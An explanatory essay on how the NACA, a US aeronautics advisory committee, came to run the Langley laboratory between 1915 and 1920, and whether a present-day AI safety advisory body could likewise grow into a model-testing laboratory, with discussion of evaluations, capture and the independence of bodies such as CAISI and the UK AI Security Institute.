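# Could an advisory body for AI safety become a testing laboratory, as the NACA did at Langley?

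## What were the NACA and Langley, and what is the question about AI?

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) was a US government body that studied the problems of flight from 1915 to 1958. Congress set it up as a committee of twelve unpaid members with a budget of $5,000 a year, and it began without staff or premises. Five years later it opened its first laboratory, the Langley Memorial Aeronautical Laboratory, on an army airfield near Hampton, Virginia. It added two more laboratories in the early 1940s, and in 1958 the United States built its space agency, NASA, on the NACA's facilities and staff. In *Model Research*, a critical history published by NASA, Roland (1985) ranks the NACA as arguably the most important and productive centre of aeronautical research in the world for most of its existence.

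The twelve members formed the Main Committee, which met twice a year, and elected seven of their number to an Executive Committee that ran the NACA between meetings. Langley also started small. Roland describes three modest buildings: a wind tunnel, a laboratory for measuring engine power, and a research building. The most important was the wind tunnel, a tube in which a fan drives air past a stationary model of a wing or aircraft so that engineers can measure the forces of flight on the ground. According to NASA's *The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*, the first staff was four engineers and eleven technicians. By 1926 the laboratory employed 121 of the NACA's 145 people, and over its lifetime the committee published more than 16,000 reports.

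The main dates below come from Roland and from NASA's *110 Years Ago*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 1915 | President Woodrow Wilson signs the act that creates the committee |
| 29 August 1916 | Congress votes the committee $85,000, seventeen times its yearly allowance, with money for a laboratory in it |
| 11 June 1920 | The NACA dedicates Langley |
| 1 October 1958 | The NACA disbands, and its laboratories and 8,000 employees pass to NASA |

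The NACA's members seem to have wanted a laboratory from the start. Langley opened in 1920, but Congress had paid for it in 1916, less than eighteen months after creating the committee. NASA's overview presents the laboratory as close to a last resort, which the committee needed because manufacturers cared only about their current products and universities doubted that aeronautics was a proper engineering science. Roland's dates fit that account badly. The members approved a budget request with $53,580 in it for a laboratory in the autumn of 1915, about six months after their first meeting, which left little time to try factories and universities first.

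The NACA never licensed aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave that job to the Commerce Department, whose new Aeronautics Branch licensed pilots, issued airworthiness certificates and investigated accidents, as the Federal Aviation Administration, today's US aviation regulator, recounts in *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. The NACA had campaigned for such a law for years. In 1920 it put forward a draft bill that would have required the army, the navy and other departments to show it their aircraft programmes before signing contracts. Under that draft, the committee could only have criticised and recommended, and the Secretary of Commerce would have made the rules. The licensing in the NACA's early history concerned patents. During the First World War it helped to settle a dispute among aircraft makers, who agreed to license their inventions to one another.

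### Models, developers and the bodies that test them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on very large amounts of data, so even its builders cannot predict everything it will do. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model that was a frontier model a year ago may not be one now. Developers are the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

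An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test what it can do, an evaluator might give it a series of computer-security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and using it to break in, and count how many it completes. To test how it behaves, the evaluator might send it requests it ought to refuse and see whether it does. A government can use the results to judge whether a new model would help people carry out, say, a cyberattack that they could not manage otherwise.

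Two government bodies that test AI appear throughout this history. The Center, the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. Its name since 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The Center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation in the UK's science and technology department and tests leading AI systems before their public release.

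### Advising, research, testing and regulating

People who compare the NACA with an AI safety body tend not to distinguish between four jobs that governments can give such bodies. The jobs differ in what they require and in what power comes with them.

An advisory body gives the government its opinion, which requires only expertise and officials willing to listen. It has no facility or enforcement power of its own. In the spring of 1921, President Warren Harding asked the NACA what the government should do about civil aviation. The committee recommended a new bureau in the Commerce Department, and Harding sent the report to Congress with his support. Congress took five years to pass a law. For AI, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts, did similar work in its *Recommendation* (2023) on how to set up the US AI Safety Institute. NAIAC could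 urge the government to lead in measuring and evaluating AI, but the institute, a separate body with its own staff, was responsible for the measuring.

Research and testing both need staff and equipment, and they can be hard to tell apart. Research looks for knowledge that applies to many designs, whereas testing measures one product. Roland shows how American agencies divided this work after the First World War. The army and navy checked specific aircraft against their specifications, while the NACA and the National Bureau of Standards studied general problems, such as how ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft to one side) work on any wing.

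The Bureau of Standards is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, and the Center is part of it. A recent NIST report is AI research in the same sense as the aileron work. It argues that evaluators of any AI system get more valid statistics when they state which statistical model they use to analyse test results. NIST also does testing in the strict sense, as when the Center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download, in April 2026.

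Langley also did a lot of testing, especially in the Second World War, when the NACA tested every type of US military aircraft that flew in it. Engineers put fighters such as the P-51B Mustang in a wind tunnel big enough for a whole aircraft to find what caused needless air resistance and how to reduce it. The line between research and testing was never firm after that. According to NASA's overview, by the late 1940s the NACA could hardly tell fundamental research from the development work it meant to leave to industry. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave its new institute both tasks from the outset, examining each new type of AI and doing fundamental research on safety.

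A regulator, by contrast, can make binding rules, grant or refuse licences, or impose penalties. After 1926 the Commerce Department could keep an unsafe aircraft out of service by withholding its certificate, a power Langley did not have. The clearest case in AI is the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them as less simple than that.

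One body can do several of these jobs at once. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary testing of AI models. The NACA added a laboratory to an advisory committee, combining advice, research and testing, and the advisory part shrank over time. Roland writes that by 1926 it had stopped being an advisory committee and become a research agency. That fairly describes how its people spent their days, but the change was less complete in law. In the 1940s the committee still had a duty to advise the President, Congress or any department that asked, according to its entry in the US Government Manual, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*.

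### Capture

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it advises on, tests or regulates. Even without bribery, officials may depend on companies for information, access to products or support in budget fights, and after some years they may see most problems as the companies do.

The NACA is a useful case because it began by keeping industry out. Of the first twelve members named in Roland's book, seven were government representatives: four army and navy officers, and the heads of the Weather Bureau, the Bureau of Standards and the Smithsonian Institution. Four more were university professors, and the last was an assistant secretary of the Treasury. This list is evidence against NASA's overview, which counts industry among the original members. Roland judges that the exclusion did not last: "Industry, excluded at first from NACA councils, came in time to dominate them."

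James Doolittle, the NACA's last chairman, took the opposite view in his foreword to the same book, maintaining that the committee had served aviation without reference to special interests. Neither man was neutral. Doolittle had led the organisation, and Roland admits that he was more alert to its shortcomings than to its virtues, partly because he wanted to prove that a historian on an agency's payroll could criticise it. Roland also points out that manufacturers who relied on the NACA's work had every reason to praise it in public, since complaints might have endangered the committee's budget or their own access to its help. The lack of public complaints from industry is therefore weak evidence against capture.

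Manufacturers had no seat on the first NACA, but industry was part of NAIAC, which advises the US government on AI, from the start. When NAIAC issued its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety, its vice chair was a senior vice president of Google, and its members included a co-founder of Anthropic and an executive of the software company Salesforce. Their presence does not prove that industry had captured the committee, and people who build AI systems know things that outsiders do not.

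### The question in three parts

Asking whether an advisory body for AI safety could follow the NACA's path involves three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

To acquire a laboratory, an advisory body would need legal authority, money, and somebody in Congress or the executive branch willing to grant them. The NACA's founding act allowed it to direct research in a laboratory if one ever came under its control. A new American committee would probably work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs most committees that advise the executive branch. A government can also create a laboratory without first setting up a committee. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new laboratory that an outside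 organisation would run on the government's behalf. The Center already tests models, so the question there is how much of a laboratory it has become.

Could the laboratory test frontier models well? Langley's engineers could keep an aircraft in a wind tunnel and change one part at a time until they understood how the aircraft behaved. A frontier model usually sits on its developer's own computers, and a newer one may replace it within months. The Center works with American developers through voluntary agreements, so what it can examine depends partly on what they agree to show. Good testing would also take skilled staff, a lot of computing power, and methods that are updated as the models change.

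A testing laboratory for AI might struggle to stay independent of the developers. If it can examine a model only with the developer's consent, it has a reason not to annoy the developer. Politicians could also influence it. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two former officials, that the government had asked the Center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials would change or soften the Center's findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the Center more prominence and more money, which the NACA's own members spent much of their time trying to secure.

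## Why was the NACA created as a committee when its founders wanted a laboratory?

Supporters of a government laboratory tried and failed four times between 1911 and 1914 to get one. Their fifth proposal was the committee that Congress approved in March 1915. Its designer, Charles Walcott, had removed most of what people had objected to in the earlier plans, including the largest item, the laboratory.

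The campaign for a laboratory grew out of embarrassment that Europe had pulled ahead within a few years of the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. France, Germany and Russia had aeronautical laboratories, and in 1909 Britain had appointed an advisory committee to oversee research at its National Physical Laboratory. American officials had reason to be wary of following. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum and research body in Washington, had spent $50,000 of government money on a flying machine that crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. According to Roland, the press ridiculed Langley and the Smithsonian closed his laboratory.

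### The four failed attempts

The Aeronautical Society, a club of aviation enthusiasts, planned to announce a national laboratory at its first annual banquet in April 1911, with President William Howard Taft as the chief guest. Shortly before the dinner, a Washington newspaper reported that the Smithsonian would run the laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards. Rear Admiral R. M. Watt, who headed the navy's Bureau of Construction and Repair, protested that the navy could already do much of this work. It had a model basin, a tank for towing scale models of ships, and Watt argued that the theory of motion was almost the same in water as in air. He was protecting his bureau's role, but his point had some merit, and Taft seems to have dropped his endorsement because of it. The Secretary of the Navy then proposed that the navy do all the government's laboratory work on aeronautics, and the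 army replied that it would have to do its own. The dispute went to a presidential commission on government efficiency, where it ended.

Captain W. Irving Chambers, the navy's adviser on aviation, had written the 1911 proposal, and in September 1912 he submitted a much fuller one. *SP-4103 Model Research*, the volume of documents that accompanies Roland's history, reprints it. Chambers wanted the laboratory to do two kinds of work, which he called verification and research. In verification, a manufacturer might pay the cost of testing a propeller to learn how much thrust it gave. In research, which Chambers thought more important, the staff would look for general laws that any designer could use. He proposed to leave engine measurements and materials tests to the government establishments already doing them, which partly answered Watt.

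Chambers's plan did include an advisory body, a small council drawn from several departments and independent of the laboratory's director. It would set the research programme and decide which outside requests to accept. The council was meant to serve the laboratory, which was what he asked the government to pay for. He guessed that the laboratory would cost $200,000 if it could use Smithsonian buildings. That choice of site revived the opposition of 1911. The plan never came to a vote in its original form, because Chambers had also asked Taft to appoint a commission to study it, and the commission's members quarrelled over where the laboratory should go.

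Taft named the 19 members on 19 December 1912, about six weeks after losing the presidential election to Woodrow Wilson. The chairman was Robert Woodward, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. Seven members came from the government and twelve from private life, and Roland remarks that four of the twelve seem to have qualified mainly because they were Republicans.

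The commission was also illegal, or at least could not lawfully do anything that cost money. After President Theodore Roosevelt created several such bodies by executive order, the U.S. Congress (1909) added a restriction to a general spending act. Section 9 of that act, which Roland's notes reproduce, barred the use of public money for the work of any commission, council or board that a law had not authorised, and barred departments from lending it staff. A bill to authorise the Woodward commission and give it $5,000 for expenses passed the Senate but failed in the House of Representatives. There, James Mann of Illinois objected that Taft had broken the law by appointing the commission first. He also feared that the Committee on Naval Affairs, which had handled the bill, would gain control of everything to do with aviation. Another congressman said he would vote for a laboratory but not for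 a commission to find out whether the country needed one.

By then the members had begun to meet anyway and were quarrelling. Their first draft made the laboratory an independent government establishment. At a meeting on 5 February 1913, seven of the ten members present were ready to put it under the Smithsonian instead. David Taylor, who ran the navy's model basin, led the opposition. He considered aeronautics a branch of engineering, a field the Smithsonian had hardly entered. Chambers saw it as a science in Langley's tradition. Richard Maclaurin, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted the laboratory near a university, and Roland suspects he had his own in mind. Samuel Stratton, director of the Bureau of Standards, reportedly wanted it in his bureau.

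Chambers made things worse by passing the draft bill to friendly members of Congress before the full commission had voted on it. Mann, a close friend of Stratton's, reportedly thought Chambers deserved a court-martial for this. The laboratory bill failed, as did an attempt to attach money for the Smithsonian to a spending bill. Supporters reintroduced their bills in the next Congress, but the bills died in committee. *Aerial Age*, an aviation magazine, wrote at the time that nearly all of Congress admitted the need for a laboratory, and it blamed "peanut politics" for the failure. The magazine had an interest in saying so, but the record mostly supports it, since the commission's members fought over who would own the laboratory and hardly any of them opposed having one.

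Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, now took over. He was a palaeontologist who had become good at explaining research to congressmen while running the US Geological Survey. He needed only the consent of the Smithsonian's board of regents to reopen Langley's old laboratory, and they gave it on 1 May 1913. They allowed him up to $10,000 from the institution's own funds to reopen it and up to $5,000 a year for five years to run it. They also told him to ask Congress for another $50,000, and in time to add more laboratories and group them into a "Bureau organization".

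President Wilson approved appointing officials to an advisory committee for the laboratory. The committee first met on 23 May. It had eleven members, seven of them from the government, and sixteen subcommittees on subjects from meteorology to aircraft design. It spent most of its time surveying what others had done. Albert Zahm, its recorder and a long-standing ally of Chambers, toured Europe's laboratories with Jerome Hunsaker, a young naval officer who would chair the NACA almost thirty years later.

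In December 1913 Walcott discovered that the 1909 law also barred his committee's government members from serving without the approval of Congress. Early in 1914 he asked the House Committee on Appropriations for the $50,000, knowing that a grant would also count as approval. One congressman wondered whether the laboratory would grow into a great new bureau, with bigger budgets every year and more government buildings in Washington. The regents' resolution had provided for such growth, so Walcott could hardly deny the possibility. The request got no further. The Comptroller of the Treasury confirmed that the committee was unlawful, and Walcott disbanded it and closed the laboratory again.

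### Walcott's smaller proposal

Europe went to war in August 1914, and many in Congress began to think the United States should prepare in case it joined. Walcott returned to his regents that December. On 30 January 1915 he showed a group of them a new plan, for an advisory committee that would coordinate the research government departments were already doing. Senator Benjamin Tillman, chairman of the Senate's Committee on Naval Affairs, had introduced the resolution to create it the day before, and Representative Ernest Roberts, himself a regent, introduced it in the House on 1 February.

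Roland is unsure whether Walcott deliberately worked through the mistakes of the previous four years, but the new plan avoided nearly all of them. Congress would create the committee, so the 1909 law could not be used against it. The House version of the resolution even cited that law as a reason to act. The committee would not belong to the Smithsonian, and the army, the navy and the Bureau of Standards would have seats. Walcott now asked for $5,000 a year, a tenth of what he had requested in 1914, and said nothing about a bureau.

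He also changed the argument. His memorandum to Tillman stressed American weakness and duplicated effort. By his figures, France had about 1,400 aeroplanes when the war began, Germany 1,000, Russia 800 and Britain 400, while the United States had 23. He listed the equipment that the Bureau of Standards, the Weather Bureau, the army and the navy could already offer, and wrote that the country needed teamwork. The drafters took the committee's duties almost word for word from the terms of the British committee. They left out the British provision for experiments in a properly equipped laboratory with a trained staff, and added a sentence about what the committee might do if it ever had a laboratory.

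Walcott revealed some of his ambitions for the committee. He told Tillman that it should be permanent, and that the results of the small first appropriation would show whether a larger one was justified. A careful reader could have inferred that he expected the committee to grow, but not that he expected it to build anything.

### Roosevelt's letter and the balance of seats

Walcott's draft gave seven seats to the government and seven to people from private life. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy, supported the plan but asked for ten members, only three of them from outside the government. He made the request in a letter to the House Committee on Naval Affairs on 12 February 1915, which *SP-4103 Model Research* prints in full. The interests of private parties, he wrote, must be "more or less commercial and influenced by such considerations". He therefore wanted government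 representatives always to have the controlling interest, so that nobody could even suspect the committee of serving private ends.

This is an early and clear statement of the worry that later writers call capture. Roosevelt's letter also served the navy's interests. He asked the committee to strike out a passage that complained of government inaction, and pointed to the navy's wind tunnel, which he called the largest in the world. He expected the departments to do the research and spend the money, with the new committee coordinating them through advice. Having fewer outsiders on the committee would give the departments more say, and the navy was one of the two with the most at stake.

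When Walcott testified on 19 February, Roberts suggested five private members as a compromise and Walcott accepted at once. It looked to Roland as if the two had arranged this beforehand. The government's share of the seats had risen a long way since the Woodward commission's first draft, as these figures from Roland and the documents show.

| Plan | Home of the laboratory | Government members | Private members |
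|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward commission, first draft, January 1913 | Independent | 6 | 10 |
| Revised draft, February 1913 | Smithsonian | 6 | 7 |
| Walcott's Smithsonian committee, 1913 | Smithsonian | 7 | 4 |
| Walcott's resolution, February 1915 | None | 7 | 7 |
| Roosevelt's suggestion, February 1915 | None | 7 | 3 |
| Act of March 1915 | None | 7 | 5 |

The House committee approved the resolution on the day Walcott testified, but the session of Congress had less than two weeks left and the calendar was full. Walcott suggested adding the text as a rider to the naval appropriations bill, which was certain to pass. He had seen agencies win their legislation that way at the Geological Survey in the 1880s. Chambers had tried a rider in 1913 without success, but this time the naval affairs committees of both houses, which could amend the bill, had already seen the proposal and liked it. The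 amendment passed without debate, while members argued about submarines and naval personnel. Wilson signed the bill on 3 March 1915, the last day of the session.

### What the act provided

The U.S. Congress (1915) created the committee in two paragraphs of a statute, between items providing $1,000,000 for naval aircraft and pay for the Naval Militia. Congress named it the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, and the members added "National" at their first meeting, on 23 April.

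The committee's duty was to "supervise and direct" scientific research on flight and to look for practical solutions. It was also to decide which problems called for experiments and to discuss how to apply the answers. Despite this wording, nothing in the act obliged the army, the navy or anyone else to take the committee's direction.

The President could appoint up to twelve unpaid members. Seven had to come from the army, the navy, the Smithsonian, the Weather Bureau and the Bureau of Standards, and up to five others had to know the needs of aeronautical science or be skilled in aeronautical engineering or a related field. Wilson made the appointments on 2 April, according to a NASA chronology. He gave one of the five other seats to a Treasury official, so the government held eight of the twelve seats.

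No manufacturer held a seat, although the act did not exclude them. An aircraft builder would easily have met its requirement of skill in aeronautical engineering. Walcott's 1913 committee had included the country's two best-known builders, Orville Wright and Glenn Curtiss, who were opponents in a bitter patent dispute. Wright did not join the NACA until 1920. Excluding industry was therefore a choice about appointments, which a later President could reverse without a change in the law.

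The $5,000 a year would run for five years and cover experiments, clerks, supplies and the members' travel. In 1913 the regents had set aside the same amount, also for five years, to run Langley's laboratory. Roland calls the committee's funding a five-year lease on life, but only the money had a time limit, and the act set no end date for the committee. The committee had to write rules for the President to approve, and each year it had to send Congress a report through him with an itemised account of its spending.

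The act mentions a laboratory in one conditional sentence. "In the event of a laboratory or laboratories" coming under the committee's direction, "either in whole or in part", the committee could conduct research and experiments there. The clause did not authorise the committee to build a laboratory, gave it no money for one, and left open who might provide it. In early 1915 the obvious candidate was the Smithsonian's existing Langley laboratory, which Walcott's memorandum had listed, with its small income, among the resources available to the new committee. The words "in whole or in part" also suit the loan of an existing facility better than the construction of a new one. This reading is an inference from the documents, since nobody in Congress discussed the clause.

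That wording was enough for the committee to run laboratories for decades, with Congress voting the money. Congress did not rewrite the committee's basic duties to include research at its three main laboratories by name until 1948, in an act that Roland reprints. The act kept the old phrase about any other laboratory that might come under the committee's direction.

### Did the committee evolve into a laboratory?

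The NACA established its research centres over the years, from what a NASA anniversary page calls "modest beginnings as an advisory committee", but its founders wanted a laboratory from the start. All four proposals in the campaigns of 1911 to 1914 were for a laboratory, and each of the detailed ones included an advisory committee to guide it. The founders did not come to want a laboratory only after finding that they could not advise well without experiments.

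"Evolve" comes closer to describing what Congress agreed to. Roland finds no evidence that most congressmen wanted a laboratory. In his view they approved "a small advisory and coordinating body", and few outside the two naval affairs committees knew much about it. He also quotes the historian A. Hunter Dupree, who thought a trick, though not an immoral one, had created the NACA.

Congress may have had no settled view on a laboratory, rather than having decided against one. Roland has to infer its intentions from limited evidence: the wording of the act, the small sum it provided and the lack of debate. Any member could have read the laboratory clause. Some congressmen had said in 1913 that they would support a laboratory, and the next Congress funded one.

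The founders did not agree among themselves either. Some would have been content to expand the Washington Navy Yard or the Bureau of Standards. A week before the first meeting, Brigadier General George Scriven, the army's chief signal officer and soon the committee's first chairman, sent the other members a long letter about what the committee should do. He focused on military flying and hoped the committee would support the armed services' requests to Congress for more money.

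Six of the twelve men Wilson appointed in 1915 had already spent months planning a laboratory, as members of the Woodward commission or Walcott's Smithsonian committee. They were Walcott, Stratton, Scriven, William Durand of Stanford University, and the officers Samuel Reber and Holden Richardson. A present-day committee on AI safety whose members had joined only to give advice would begin without that preparation, even if its founding law contained the same clause.

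## How did the committee get its laboratory between 1915 and 1920?

The members of the NACA asked for a laboratory before they had given much advice. In October 1915, six months after their first meeting, General Scriven, the chairman, urged them to "make an urgent appeal for money" to build one. Within two weeks, the members approved a budget request at a special meeting. They asked for $85,000 for the next fiscal year, including $53,580 for the laboratory. They also asked for eleven more staff, including clerks, draftsmen and mechanics. They discussed hiring a laboratory director but did not budget a salary for one.

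In his appeal, Scriven, who headed army aviation, cited a request that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had made a month earlier. Daniels had asked his new advisory panel, the Naval Consulting Board, how to set up a research laboratory. Roland cannot tell whether Scriven was supporting Daniels or trying to stop the navy from monopolising the government's research on flight. He suspects rivalry, because the services later manoeuvred over where the laboratory should go.

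### Daniels refuses, and Walcott goes to work

The committee's $5,000 a year was still an item in the navy's budget, so the request went to Daniels, who refused to include it. In November he explained to President Wilson that the sum requested was very large, that the committee existed for aviation in general rather than for the navy, and that he was already asking for money for the Naval Consulting Board. He also thought that by asking for buildings and equipment, the members were "getting outside of their position as advisors merely" and starting a new establishment. Wilson agreed completely and thought the committee would be making a great mistake that might "imperil the success of the whole plan of advice".

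Daniels had his own reasons for objecting, since he was considering a laboratory for the navy and had a large budget request to protect. But his objection was a fair reading of what Congress had approved in March, which included neither a laboratory nor money for one.

The committee appointed Walcott and Samuel Stratton, the head of the Bureau of Standards, to rescue the request, and on 17 February 1916 they called on Daniels. Walcott reported that he had also seen the President. He testified before the House Committee on Naval Affairs as well. *Engineer in Charge* (Hansen 1987), a history of the Langley laboratory, describes how he answered the old complaint that a new laboratory would duplicate the navy's work. Walcott used the NACA's advisory role as an argument for giving it a laboratory. He said the army and navy officers on the NACA knew what their own services could do and would help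 decide whether a problem should go to the navy, the War Department, the Bureau of Standards or the new laboratory.

Congress voted the money on 29 August 1916, and Wilson signed the bill. Roland's narrative gives a round figure of $85,000. The appendices to his history, which NASA (2023) has put online, list $82,515.70 in new money, and the standing $5,000 brought the year's total to $87,515.70. Of this, $69,000 went to construction, well above the $53,580 in the first request.

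Nobody knows what changed Wilson's mind. Roland found nothing in Walcott's papers about a meeting with the President that winter, or about what Walcott and Stratton told Daniels.

### A site on the army's land

Within two months of the vote Walcott was chairing a subcommittee to find a site. The NACA could not afford to buy and develop land, so its members hoped to share a research station with the army and the navy, which would also lend the young committee some prestige. Congress had authorised the army to spend up to $300,000 on an experimental airfield, and a board of army officers compared fifteen tracts in seven states. On 23 November 1916 Walcott's subcommittee endorsed the army's choice, 1,650 acres of flat land by the Back River near Hampton, Virginia.

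The site had a mild but changeable climate, lay an overnight steamer ride from Washington, and let pilots fly over both land and water. Roland thinks these advantages mattered less to the committee than the chance to share a site with the armed services. Hampton's businessmen had also worked hard to sell the land. The town had lost its liquor trade when Virginia banned alcohol, and a few of its leading men quietly took cheap options on the farmland before offering it to the army. Hansen puts the price at $290,000, more than three times the committee's total funds for that year. The army set aside a corner of the land for the NACA.

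The navy never joined the shared site. In December 1916 Holden Richardson, a naval officer on the committee, warned Walcott not to treat his own support for the site as a promise from the Navy Department.

### Building at Langley Field

The NACA broke ground at Hampton on 17 July 1917, three months after the United States entered the war. By then the army's contractor was struggling to find workers and materials, and the base fell so far behind schedule that the army's chief signal officer called it "the neck in the bottle of the aircraft program". The army needed somewhere to develop aircraft at once, so it set up an engineering centre at McCook Field, near Dayton, Ohio. In August it named the Hampton base Langley Field, after Samuel Langley, and used it for training. After the armistice it moved its remaining experimental work to McCook. The committee had chosen Hampton largely to be near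 the army's researchers and now had to work without them.

The committee still depended on the army for almost everything else. The army had replaced its contractor with soldiers, who also put up the NACA's buildings. John Victory, a clerk who had been the committee's first employee in 1915, was pleased to get free labour, though it led to disputes over who should rate and promote the men. The committee also had no formal right to the ground. In December 1916 it asked the army to assign it a plot, and it had to ask three more times before the War Department agreed in April 1919, when the committee's first building was already standing there.

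One early arrival at Langley Field remembered "the muddiest mud, the weediest weeds" and the most ferocious mosquitoes in the world. Influenza killed 46 workers there between September 1918 and January 1919. Housing caused the most bitter arguments, because the town of Hampton was several miles away, no public transport came closer than four miles, and the army wanted the few houses on the base for its own people. The engineers sometimes ran their engine laboratory late, when electricity was easier to get, and the noise disturbed the officers' club next door.

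In July 1919 John DeKlyn, the engineer in charge of construction, advised the committee to leave Langley. He argued that the laboratory would always depend on the army for quarters, power, transport and roads. Edward Warner, the laboratory's chief scientist, agreed, and thought the only reason to stay was that the buildings were already going up. The committee asked in its 1919 annual report to move to Bolling Field, a new air base in Washington. Congress did not want to abandon buildings it had paid for, and Bolling Field proved to have drawbacks too. By February 1920 DeKlyn was looking for another job, after repeated quarrels with Victory over paperwork.

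The committee dedicated the laboratory on 11 June 1920. Twenty-five aircraft flew past in formation, and the staff demonstrated the NACA's first wind tunnel, whose design was already nearly out of date. Admiral David Taylor, who before the war had opposed a laboratory under the Smithsonian, predicted that aeronautical engineers would visit the tunnel as they would a shrine. The commander of the airfield, Colonel William Hensley, stayed away. According to a NACA engineer, he ordered his officers to remain at their posts that afternoon, and called a meeting four days later to discuss how to get the committee off the field.

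### Money and staff

The committee's budget and staff grew quickly once it had a laboratory to build. The figures below come from the appendices to Roland's history. Fiscal years ended on 30 June, and the staff counts up to 1918 are for December.

| Fiscal year | Voted by Congress | Construction share | Staff | Staff at Langley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | $5,000 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1916 | $5,000 | none | 1 | 0 |
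| 1917 | $87,516 | $69,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 1918 | $112,000 | $40,000 | 40 | 3 (estimate) |
| 1919 | $205,000 | $38,000 | 44 | 11 |
| 1920 | $175,000 | $5,400 | 63 | 27 |

The original grant of $5,000 a year ended after 1919, as Congress had specified, and by then it made up about 2% of the committee's money.

Construction took $147,000 of the roughly $414,500 that Congress voted for 1915 to 1919, or about 35%. Roland nonetheless writes that the laboratory used more than half of the committee's budget in those years. Both figures can be right, because the committee counted permanent equipment, such as the apparatus for measuring engine power, as general spending rather than construction. Hansen estimates that Langley accounted for about 90% of all NACA spending between 1917 and 1939. That must be too high for the war years, because reports and subcommittees together took 23% by Roland's account.

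In 1918 nearly all the committee's new employees were at headquarters in Washington. Langley had 11 people in 1919 and 27 in 1920, so the first staff of fifteen in NASA's overview probably dates from between those counts. Roland attributes the growth in staff to new facilities, which needed people to run them, who soon wanted more facilities. That describes the 1920s well, but not 1918.

### What the laboratory displaced

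While the buildings went up at Hampton, the committee paid others to do research. It spent most of its first year's money on work at private institutions, and most of its later contracts went to universities. The largest contract by far paid for propeller experiments by William Durand of Stanford, a committee member who took an active part in the selection. Roland thinks Durand was probably the best man for the work. He also finds no sign that the members saw a conflict of interest, although they were careful to keep businessmen off the committee for fear that companies would use its work for their own benefit. The engine subcommittee sent its research to the Bureau of Standards, whose director, Stratton, also sat on the committee.

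This programme was small. The committee spent 11% of its wartime money on reports and 12% on subcommittee work. Outsiders volunteered more than half the reports that the NACA published under its own name. In a 1974 study that Roland quotes, Alice Quinlan concluded that the committee made "virtually no technical contribution to the war effort". The army took its research problems to the National Research Council, another wartime body, even though the army's chief signal officer sat on the NACA.

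The laboratory could not help either. Langley was meant to have the equipment to test the Liberty, the aircraft engine that the United States developed for the war, but when American engineers had a prototype in July 1917, the airfield had no permanent buildings.

The committee was more useful as an adviser and go-between, work that needed no laboratory. On 8 June 1916 it brought the country's aircraft-engine makers together with the army and navy officers who bought engines. Walcott told them there was "not a good American motor made". Howard Coffin, of the Hudson Motor Company, complained that government departments kept passing him from one to another, and Captain Mark Bristol of the navy replied that he wanted an engine whatever it cost. The two sides agreed to settle specifications and production through the committee's engine subcommittee, and Roland credits that cooperation with producing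 the Liberty engine. The committee also screened inventions for the War Department, and its proposal for an Aircraft Production Board led to the body that bought the country's military aircraft.

In the annual report for 1917, the committee's members openly described its work so far as partly preparation for what it would do at Langley. In August 1918 one member, Joseph Ames, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and later the NACA's chairman, complained that the work was "99% clerical" and that nobody had set out the committee's purpose. By then the committee had been building the laboratory for a year but had not decided what to study there.

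### Which causes does the record support?

Support from friendly committees in Congress is the best-documented reason the NACA got its laboratory. The House Committee on Naval Affairs approved the NACA's founding act in 1915 and heard Walcott's case for the laboratory in 1916, and both times Congress provided the money in a naval bill. Using naval bills also gave Daniels a chance to block the request. He lost that chance in 1917, when the government's chief accounting officer ruled that the NACA was an independent agency, and from fiscal 1919 Congress funded it through a separate law.

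The war helped the committee mainly before the United States entered it. Congress voted for the laboratory in August 1916, when many members wanted the country to prepare for war, and more than seven months before it declared war on Germany. American entry then caused much of the trouble at Hampton, because it made workers and materials scarce and drove the army's engineers to Ohio.

Daniels and Wilson turned the request down, Walcott went to see them, and Congress then granted it in full. That sequence suggests Walcott made the difference, but without a record of the conversations, nobody can separate the effect of his persuasion from that of nine months of growing anxiety about the war in Europe.

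The laboratory clause in the 1915 act mattered more after the vote than before it, because the committee did not have to ask for a new law to build. Congress did not seriously question the NACA's authority to do so until the early 1950s.

Nobody in Congress had reason to fight over $5,000 a year, so the small first request helps explain why the act passed in 1915. It explains much less about the funding in 1916. Daniels objected to the size of the later request, although it was well under half of the $200,000 that Captain Chambers had wanted in 1912.

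The army also helped by providing land and soldiers' labour, without which $69,000 would have bought much less of a laboratory. As a result, the NACA depended for years on the army, which did not want it there.

Other explanations rely on hindsight. When the members asked for a laboratory, they had done little more than survey aeronautical work at universities, flying clubs, manufacturers and government departments. The NACA is therefore weak evidence that giving advice leads a committee to need a laboratory.

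Roland's judgement that the first laboratory money virtually assured the NACA's survival and growth also partly reflects hindsight. In 1919 the committee's appropriation fell by 15%, and its members wanted to leave Langley. They stayed mostly because Congress would not write off the buildings.

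## What did Langley test, and who used the results?

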